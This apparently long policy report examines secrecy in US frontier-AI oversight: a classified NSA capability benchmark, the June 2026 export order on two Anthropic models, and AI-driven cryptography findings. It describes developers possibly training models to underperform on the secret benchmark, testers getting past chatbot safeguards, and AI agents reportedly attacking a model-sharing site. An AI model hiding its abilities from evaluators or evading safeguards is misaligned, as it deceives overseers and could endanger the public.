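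Despite the refusal, the index shows that officials were already clearing trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. They offered the draft order as the record of legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so there may be no separate legal opinion to release. The final order cites only "the Constitution and the laws" and names no statute. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE, which may mean that officials had not written any.

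The documents that Bot Mutiny had reviewed by November 6 included no court ruling on the exemptions. The public-records law lets a judge read the seven withheld pages in private, which would not take long.

### The case for a secret test

Officials have defended the secrecy mostly in general terms. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI*, the White House has argued that some parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

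A developer that knows the benchmark's tasks can train its model to score low on them, and it may want to, because a covered model faces delay. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and a model that completes at least 30 is covered. A company finds that its new model completes 33, so it trains the model to refuse five of those, which lowers the score to 28. The model still has all its skill, and a user who words a request differently may get it to help.

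This argument would be much stronger if the review were compulsory, as some of the bills before Congress would make it. At present a company can avoid the test by not taking part. But a company that takes part to keep good relations with the government might still want to score low, so the problem remains.

Publishing the tasks could also help foreign governments. If the benchmark included a particular kind of power-grid controller, a foreign agency could infer that American officials thought the controller vulnerable and train its own models to attack it. That is a good reason to hide the tasks, but not to hide a bare score such as 30 out of 50, which no one can interpret without knowing the tasks.

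A Semafor columnist suggested that the review mainly gives the government a head start on upcoming models. Early access could help with both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep that private anyway. The columnist also thought there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The framework is only seven pages long, which is consistent with that view. But if the review process is thin, secrecy does more to protect officials from criticism than to protect the country from its enemies.

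The head start could create suspicion abroad. Foreign governments know that leading American models may spend up to a month with the NSA, a codebreaking agency, but they cannot see the terms. A cautious Chinese official could assume that the NSA uses the month to prepare attacks, and could argue for a similar arrangement at home. American officials could not easily disprove that assumption without showing what they do with the models.

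### Duties, favours and oversight

Developers outside the briefings do not know what the government expects of them. A small company with a strong closed model cannot tell whether officials would consider the model state of the art, and Semafor reported that firms may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Some companies that publish their weights told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. A White House official said, however, that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on a draft.

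Complaints came from across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that nobody can win a race by giving the rules to only some of the competitors. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had signed a letter asking for the rules to be published. Pressure had grown after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

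Outsiders also have no way to check for favouritism. In early August De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access and found no published criteria for choosing them. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses while theirs remain open.

Allen (2026) wrote for Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies and had not earned blind trust. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the label as unlawful retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin wrote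 that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

The ruling shows how a court can detect retaliation, though it concerned a procurement decision and is not evidence that officials have rigged the model review. Lin compared the government's stated security concerns with its words and conduct, and found that days before applying the label, the Defense Secretary had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology. If the NSA director unfairly designated a model as covered, the evidence would be classified scores and a classified threshold, which the developer might never see. The order also gives the developer no legal claim to bring.

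Congress has not had much more information. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, said that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Members have also lost the public assessments by the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the centre to stop issuing them. More recently, officials asked the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Mexican broadcaster N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The centre gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. Some people quoted in the story thought moving closer to the president might bring it more money and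 attention, while critics feared political appointees would soften its findings.

Without published assessments, people have to rely on public remarks. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into classified systems. The claim is alarming if taken at face value, but nobody can tell from the remark alone whether the model was taking part in an authorised exercise, what tools and access its operators gave it, or whether a good human team would have got in just as easily. If Mythos beat defences that no human team had beaten, that would be a strong argument for reviewing models before release. If the systems were badly defended, the urgent job would be to repair them, whatever happened to the model. Warner may have known how the break-in happened, but most people who heard his claim could not find out.

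The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a report on a similar finding, whereas Warner's listeners had no comparable document. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get attack plans from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours of testing each. In November the GAO published the result but withheld the prompts and methods, and did not say which model had given which answers. Readers could still see the study's weak points. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, and the GAO agreed. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit and is about to chair the Senate's homeland security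 committee, promised early hearings on AI risks.

### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy proposes making a standing rule of what the GAO did in a single report. Officials would keep the test tasks classified but publish the criteria that bring a model under review. The precedent is American export control, which used published key lengths, such as 56 bits, to decide which encryption products needed closer control. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible value. A company could check its product's key length against the rules, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

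Unlike with encryption, a developer cannot tell from a model's design how well it can hack, because the ability emerges in training and testers have to measure it. Their result also depends on the tools they give the model. The nearest equivalent to a key length is the amount of computing used in training, which a company knows in advance. Biden's revoked order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy supports using such a threshold only as a first screen. More efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing, developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and a small amount of further training can add abilities that the original total doesn't reflect.

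Officials could also publish a description of the abilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Developers could then test for those abilities with their own tasks and ask the NSA to rule on borderline cases. Rivals would learn very little from the description, since any competent security expert would name the same abilities.

The encryption precedent also shows what happens when companies design products to meet a published limit. In the 1990s American firms stayed within the export rules by selling weakened versions of their software abroad, with 40-bit keys, which suited a government that wanted foreigners to have weaker codes. An AI developer that actually removed some of its model's hacking ability to stay below a public threshold would likewise be doing what the government wanted. The danger is a developer that only hides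 the ability, and secret tasks are a good way to catch one, so the two parts of De Mooy's proposal support each other.

Other governments have published more. In the EU, a developer whose model reaches the computing threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks. In the United States, by contrast, the public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so in September, CBS News reported. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. State officials don't test models before release, so they have no test to keep secret, which makes these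 laws a looser comparison than the EU's. But they show that a company's duties can be public even when many of its technical details are secret.

Banking offers another comparison. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that a bank's outside auditors have to understand what counts as a violation. Bank regulators publish their rules on how much capital a bank must hold but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. A similar split would suit AI, with public criteria and confidential scores.

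De Mooy would also require a written reason for each decision, yearly statistics on how many models officials had reviewed and the results, and automatic permission to release a model when the review period ends. None of these would reveal a test task. Automatic release is the riskiest, because the NSA might find something serious on the last day. To address this, De Mooy would require officials who want to hold a model back after the deadline to name the law that lets them.

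Outsiders could not judge the quality of the secret test from published criteria alone. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using outside assessors with security clearances, drawn from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already do secret work and take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. The Federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. Because the NSA is part of that department, they would be assessing their own client's work. The GAO would be a more independent check on the NSA's benchmark because it answers to Congress, and it has already shown that it can test models covertly.

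## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

The review of frontier models is voluntary, but the June 2026 export order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models was mandatory. The government withdrew the order after 18 days without publishing the evidence behind it.

### From release to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in critical software.

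Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required a licence before the company gave either model to any "foreign person" in the world and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It gave no reason. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

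Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on June 26, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

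According to the account of the June 30 letter in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce may bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Anthropic also publicly offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power for tests. The government could not have compelled any of this through the voluntary review.

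### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It normally does so through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells that company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. For example, a maker of chip machinery might always have shipped to a certain Chinese factory without a licence. If a letter covering those shipments arrives on Monday, an unlicensed shipment on Tuesday is illegal, even though no published rule has changed and the maker's competitors may not know about the letter.

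BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Keeping those letters private is useful because a buyer who learned of a coming restriction could order elsewhere. Privacy was much less useful in Anthropic's case because millions of customers noticed the shutdown. The letter's text stayed private for four days, until Bloomberg published it.

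Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

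The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague has exported it to India. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

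Lutnick's letter named deemed exports and covered foreigners "wherever located", so it included Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such a control might bar some of the people the company needed to fix the problem. Customers were also at risk, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their internal software automatically sent foreign employees' requests to either model.

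### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers first had to guess which legal power the government had used. Just Security's early analysis pointed to Commerce's authority over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both report that the published letter cited two other provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

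Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order also restricted Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice process that Section 4817 requires. They also asked for the evidence and offered to hear it in a classified session (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

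A more basic objection is that using a model on a company's servers is not an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, source code or design. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule also excludes machine-readable object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

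In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power. It is only modest evidence that BIS did lack it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and one chamber cannot determine what existing law means.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to respond that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Commerce's response would be weak, because the regulations exclude object code despite a similar risk.

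The better reply is that a model's output can itself be controlled, because export rules define controlled technology by its content, whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a company running a closed model is the exporter of such output, because it decides who gets access. The company could face civil liability even if a user tricked the model. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, testers asked plain questions, without tricks, and got models from each of four leading American developers to produce information that probably counted as restricted defence data in at least one category.

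This reply avoids the question of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports controls on particular answers to particular people. Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. To justify stopping all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Under the published law, the order looks weakest when applied to ordinary customers and strongest when applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights.

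On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the legal question, which probably removed the best chance of a ruling. Mayer Brown suggested a more open approach for next time, in which BIS could publish a control that applied to every developer once officials had identified the technical features that worried them.

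### The disputed flaw

According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the government issued the export order because a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Rozenshtein reports that, in Sacks's account, the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

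The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic agrees that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, but it disputes how much this mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

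Anthropic's account is more specific, and other researchers who have the Amazon report could check it. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and tested its own claim, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call", and that such evaluations were the job of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a hole, but outsiders can't tell without the centre's findings.

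The missing evidence also made it easier to suspect the government's motives. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, celebrated the order. More than 100 security experts, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked officials to lift the order, which had taken a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use others.

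Anthropic's fix was a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. If weaker models could do the same work, the filter made attacks only slightly harder.

### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners on June 26 and told the government who they were. Officials approved customers case by case, and their criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered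 release* (2026).

The White House then cleared a general release, which OpenAI set for July 9, about two weeks after the limited one. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

OpenAI's customers lost less than Anthropic's because they were waiting for a model they had never had. But the request to OpenAI was harder to challenge than the letter to Anthropic. The letter cited statutes that lawyers could dispute, and a customer could sue over it. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no order to contest. Kessler later connected the two approaches when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the June review.

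### What allied governments said and did

The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. Some commentators called this American power a "kill switch". Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, said in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never really felt it.

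Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea "to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said his country could not rely on the goodwill of partners able to cut off access. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026) reported that Austria had proposed that the EU host Anthropic. G7 leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in France a few days after the order but did not discuss it, according to RUSI.

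Some plans that look like responses to the order predate it. On June 3, the European Commission announced its package for technological independence, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years. On June 8, the British company Cosine announced industry backing for a "sovereign" frontier model, though its partners had signed only memoranda of understanding.

The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models, raised €3 billion in September, the largest share sale by a European technology company. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* links the importance of such companies to the June cutoff. But four days after the order, Mistral was reportedly already in talks to raise $3.5 billion, or about €3 billion. The order may have made investors more eager, but it does not seem to have increased the amount raised.

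By autumn, Europe's leaders were moving away from building frontier models. In mid-September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop the leading technology to get the most from it, according to the Armenian news report *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (mitk.am, 2026). Mistral called this a strategic mistake. Cost explains much of the retreat. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes cites a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for Europe to build a frontier model, more than 260 times what Mistral raised.

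European agencies took their firmest steps away from American suppliers in a different field. France's domestic intelligence agency said in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm, and its German counterpart also changed supplier. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes this as part of a gradual shift toward home-grown systems for national security data. Those agencies could buy a European product, but no European equivalent of Mythos 5 was available.

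Most governments focused on regaining access. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals, while the United States was still restricting which models they could use. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said that governments planned to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

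The EU's cybersecurity agency waited longest for access. Anthropic had proposed giving it Mythos in late May, and the export order complicated talks that were already slow. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 in September. Its deal with Anthropic did not include the newer Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter said Britain's institute had not received that version either.

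## Secret findings in cryptography, from the 1970s to December 2026

The June export order restricted models that customers were already using. The discoveries behind the December warning were harder to contain because they were mathematics, which a person can write on a few sheets of paper or remember. American and British officials had dealt with such secrets before. In the 1970s academics and companies began to do original work in cryptography, the mathematics of scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can unscramble them. Until then governments had done almost all of this work.

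### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a US agency stop an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application. If the agency's head believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. This standard is looser than the one for classification, which requires an official to be able to identify or describe the damage. An inventor who disobeys the order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

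Patent applications worried officials because they explain an invention so fully. The House Committee on Government Operations recounted a Navy patent lawyer's 1950 testimony about a paint that kept ships' hulls clean for 18 months. He said he would give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time, but he wanted the patent application kept secret because it was "a book which tells the complete story".

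Congress passed the Act during the Korean War and tied its orders to President Truman's declaration of emergency, which kept them in force for 27 years. The number of orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. By 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims since 1945.

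In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to two groups of private cryptographers. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler called the Phasorphone. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, after his chancellor protested publicly, and Nicolai's in October, after he took his case to the press and Congress. Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error.

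The orders silenced the inventors for about two months in one case and six in the other, but drew national publicity to both inventions. Researchers also learned from the orders how to avoid the law, which covers only patent applicants. Three scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had let *Scientific American* describe their new cipher, RSA, in August 1977, months before they applied for a patent. A secrecy order would have been pointless by the time they applied, but they lost their patent rights in most other countries by publishing early.

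### Voluntary review of papers

Inman wanted some control over papers as well as patents, but the constitutional presumption against prior restraint was an obstacle. Justice Department lawyers had advised the White House in 1978 that using arms export rules to censor cryptography papers would be unconstitutional. Inman turned to persuasion instead. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication.

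The NSA could ask an author to delay, change or drop a paper, but the author could refuse. If the author and the agency disagreed, a small committee that included outsiders could give an opinion. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, argued that the public needed good cryptography to protect its data, and that the agency had not shown that published research had done harm.

Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few papers, so the review probably did little harm to science. It is less clear how much the review protected. In 1989 Ralph Merkle of Xerox wrote a paper on fast ciphers for software, and the NSA asked Xerox not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. Like the hydrogen bomb letter of 1979, the paper was short enough for one determined person to release.

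Secrecy orders continued alongside the review. In 1987 the Army obtained one against three Israeli scientists who had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already lectured on the work abroad, and the government soon withdrew the order.

### Public-key encryption in Britain

RSA was the first practical published example of public-key encryption. In older ciphers, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they have to exchange safely beforehand. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

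A toy version of RSA uses the prime numbers 3 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message "4", a stranger calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 is private, but anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work it out. Real systems multiply primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find the primes from the product. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* stresses that RSA's security rests on an unproven assumption that some operations are easier to do than to undo. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common family, rests on the same kind of assumption about a different problem and needs much shorter keys.

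Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and the MIT scientists followed with RSA in 1977. Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, had already made the same discoveries in secret. James Ellis, one of its engineers, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, worked out essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key in 1974. The agency judged the methods impractical on the computers of the day and shelved them. It acknowledged the work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

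Secrecy kept the idea of public-key encryption from others for six years after Ellis's paper, but only three years after Cocks made it workable. GCHQ may have valued the delay, because public-key encryption also helps the people it spies on. But it made little use of the invention in that time, while outsiders built an industry on theirs within a few years. Diffie and Hellman also saw that a private key could sign a document, which the British had missed. GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years, which protected only its own habits and denied Ellis public credit in his lifetime.

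### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

Around the same time, IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA had advised on the design, and neither it nor IBM would explain the choice of the tables that scramble the data. Many academics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables for its own use.

In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences that appear in the output more often than chance allows, which gives clues to the key. Biham and Shamir broke several other ciphers easily, but DES held up surprisingly well. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design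 DES at IBM, explained that IBM had found the attack in 1974 and chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. IBM kept the attack secret because the NSA thought the United States would lose its lead over other countries if it were disclosed.

The secret lasted 16 years, far longer than the British one. It gave the NSA an advantage against any foreign cipher whose designers did not know the attack, though outsiders do not know how often the agency used it. These included civilian ciphers, whose users were also unaware of the attack. The secrecy also damaged trust in the NSA, which had strengthened the DES tables but could not say so without revealing the attack. Suspicion of a hidden weakness therefore lasted for well over a decade. The critics were right, however, that the key was too short. The agency had persuaded IBM to shorten it to 56 bits, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that found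 a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys.

### From summer talks to a public warning

Anthropic published some of its models' early successes against encryption. AI Frontiers mentions that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found new attacks on two algorithms, one of them a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Governments have therefore been moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on different mathematics. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

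That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that their models were improving much faster than expected at the relevant mathematics. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, this meant confining it to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

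The public learned nothing about these talks that autumn. On October 1 the NSA announced new post-quantum measures for military and intelligence systems, citing the threat from quantum computers.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main post-quantum standards, by an internal model. Lattice problems involve finding particular points in grids with hundreds of dimensions. The most important paper describes an attack on some of these problems that would need a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic showed the results to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. The company thought the results had no practical consequences yet but lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". The panel found that the attack did not break the standards,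 though it expected the attack to improve.

Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. It urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The same day it issued a calmer joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then jointly backed the government's guidance. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a cryptographer who called such an NSA warning "quite rare".

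A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic published, but would not name the companies responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

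On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. For the previous three days, the public had known the two companies only as supporters of a warning that was based on their own work. They said the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithm and would not say exactly when they had found the flaws.

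Google's part is unclear, since VandeHei lists it among the companies that reported progress but the December 5 statement covers only two companies. It is also uncertain whether the pause happened. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the statement confirms that encryption tests continue. The companies did write, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they may still have stopped the particular work that alarmed the NSA.

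### "Significant" and "not immediate and widespread"

The NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice. The agency and its partners wrote in the joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, though many readers thought they contradicted each other.

In its notice, the NSA added the AI discoveries to the existing danger from quantum computers and called the combination significant. The agency was also writing for people who guard secrets that must last for many years. Adversaries already collect encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. A military plan that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk if a foreign service records it in 2026 and learns to decrypt it in 2032, whereas an online shopper's card details will have expired by then. The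 joint statement was for everyone, and its wording did not rule out an immediate threat to a few valuable targets or a widespread one later.

The amount of computing an attack needs also matters. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with the best published method takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. If a new method cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps it would need two weeks, and a government could attack chosen targets. Officials have not disclosed how many steps the newly discovered attack needs. VandeHei reported that the companies thought success would take a great deal of computing, which suggests the number is high, though outsiders cannot confirm that.

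Companies also took on the expense of upgrading their encryption sooner, which pointed to a serious finding. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 after officials briefed it, with most critical systems due by the end of March, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

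### What a warning without details gives away

The companies and the government chose to warn people without giving details of the method. Publishing it would have let outside cryptographers check it and shown defenders exactly what to replace, but attackers could have used it before most organisations had switched. Saying nothing would have kept attackers ignorant for a while, as IBM's silence did, but banks and hospitals would have kept working to deadlines in the 2030s.

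A warning still helps rivals, because a state that knows an attack exists can justify spending far more to find it. Soviet scientists similarly learned from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. Outsiders also began to reconstruct the finding within hours. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who proposed as one explanation that somebody had found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers.

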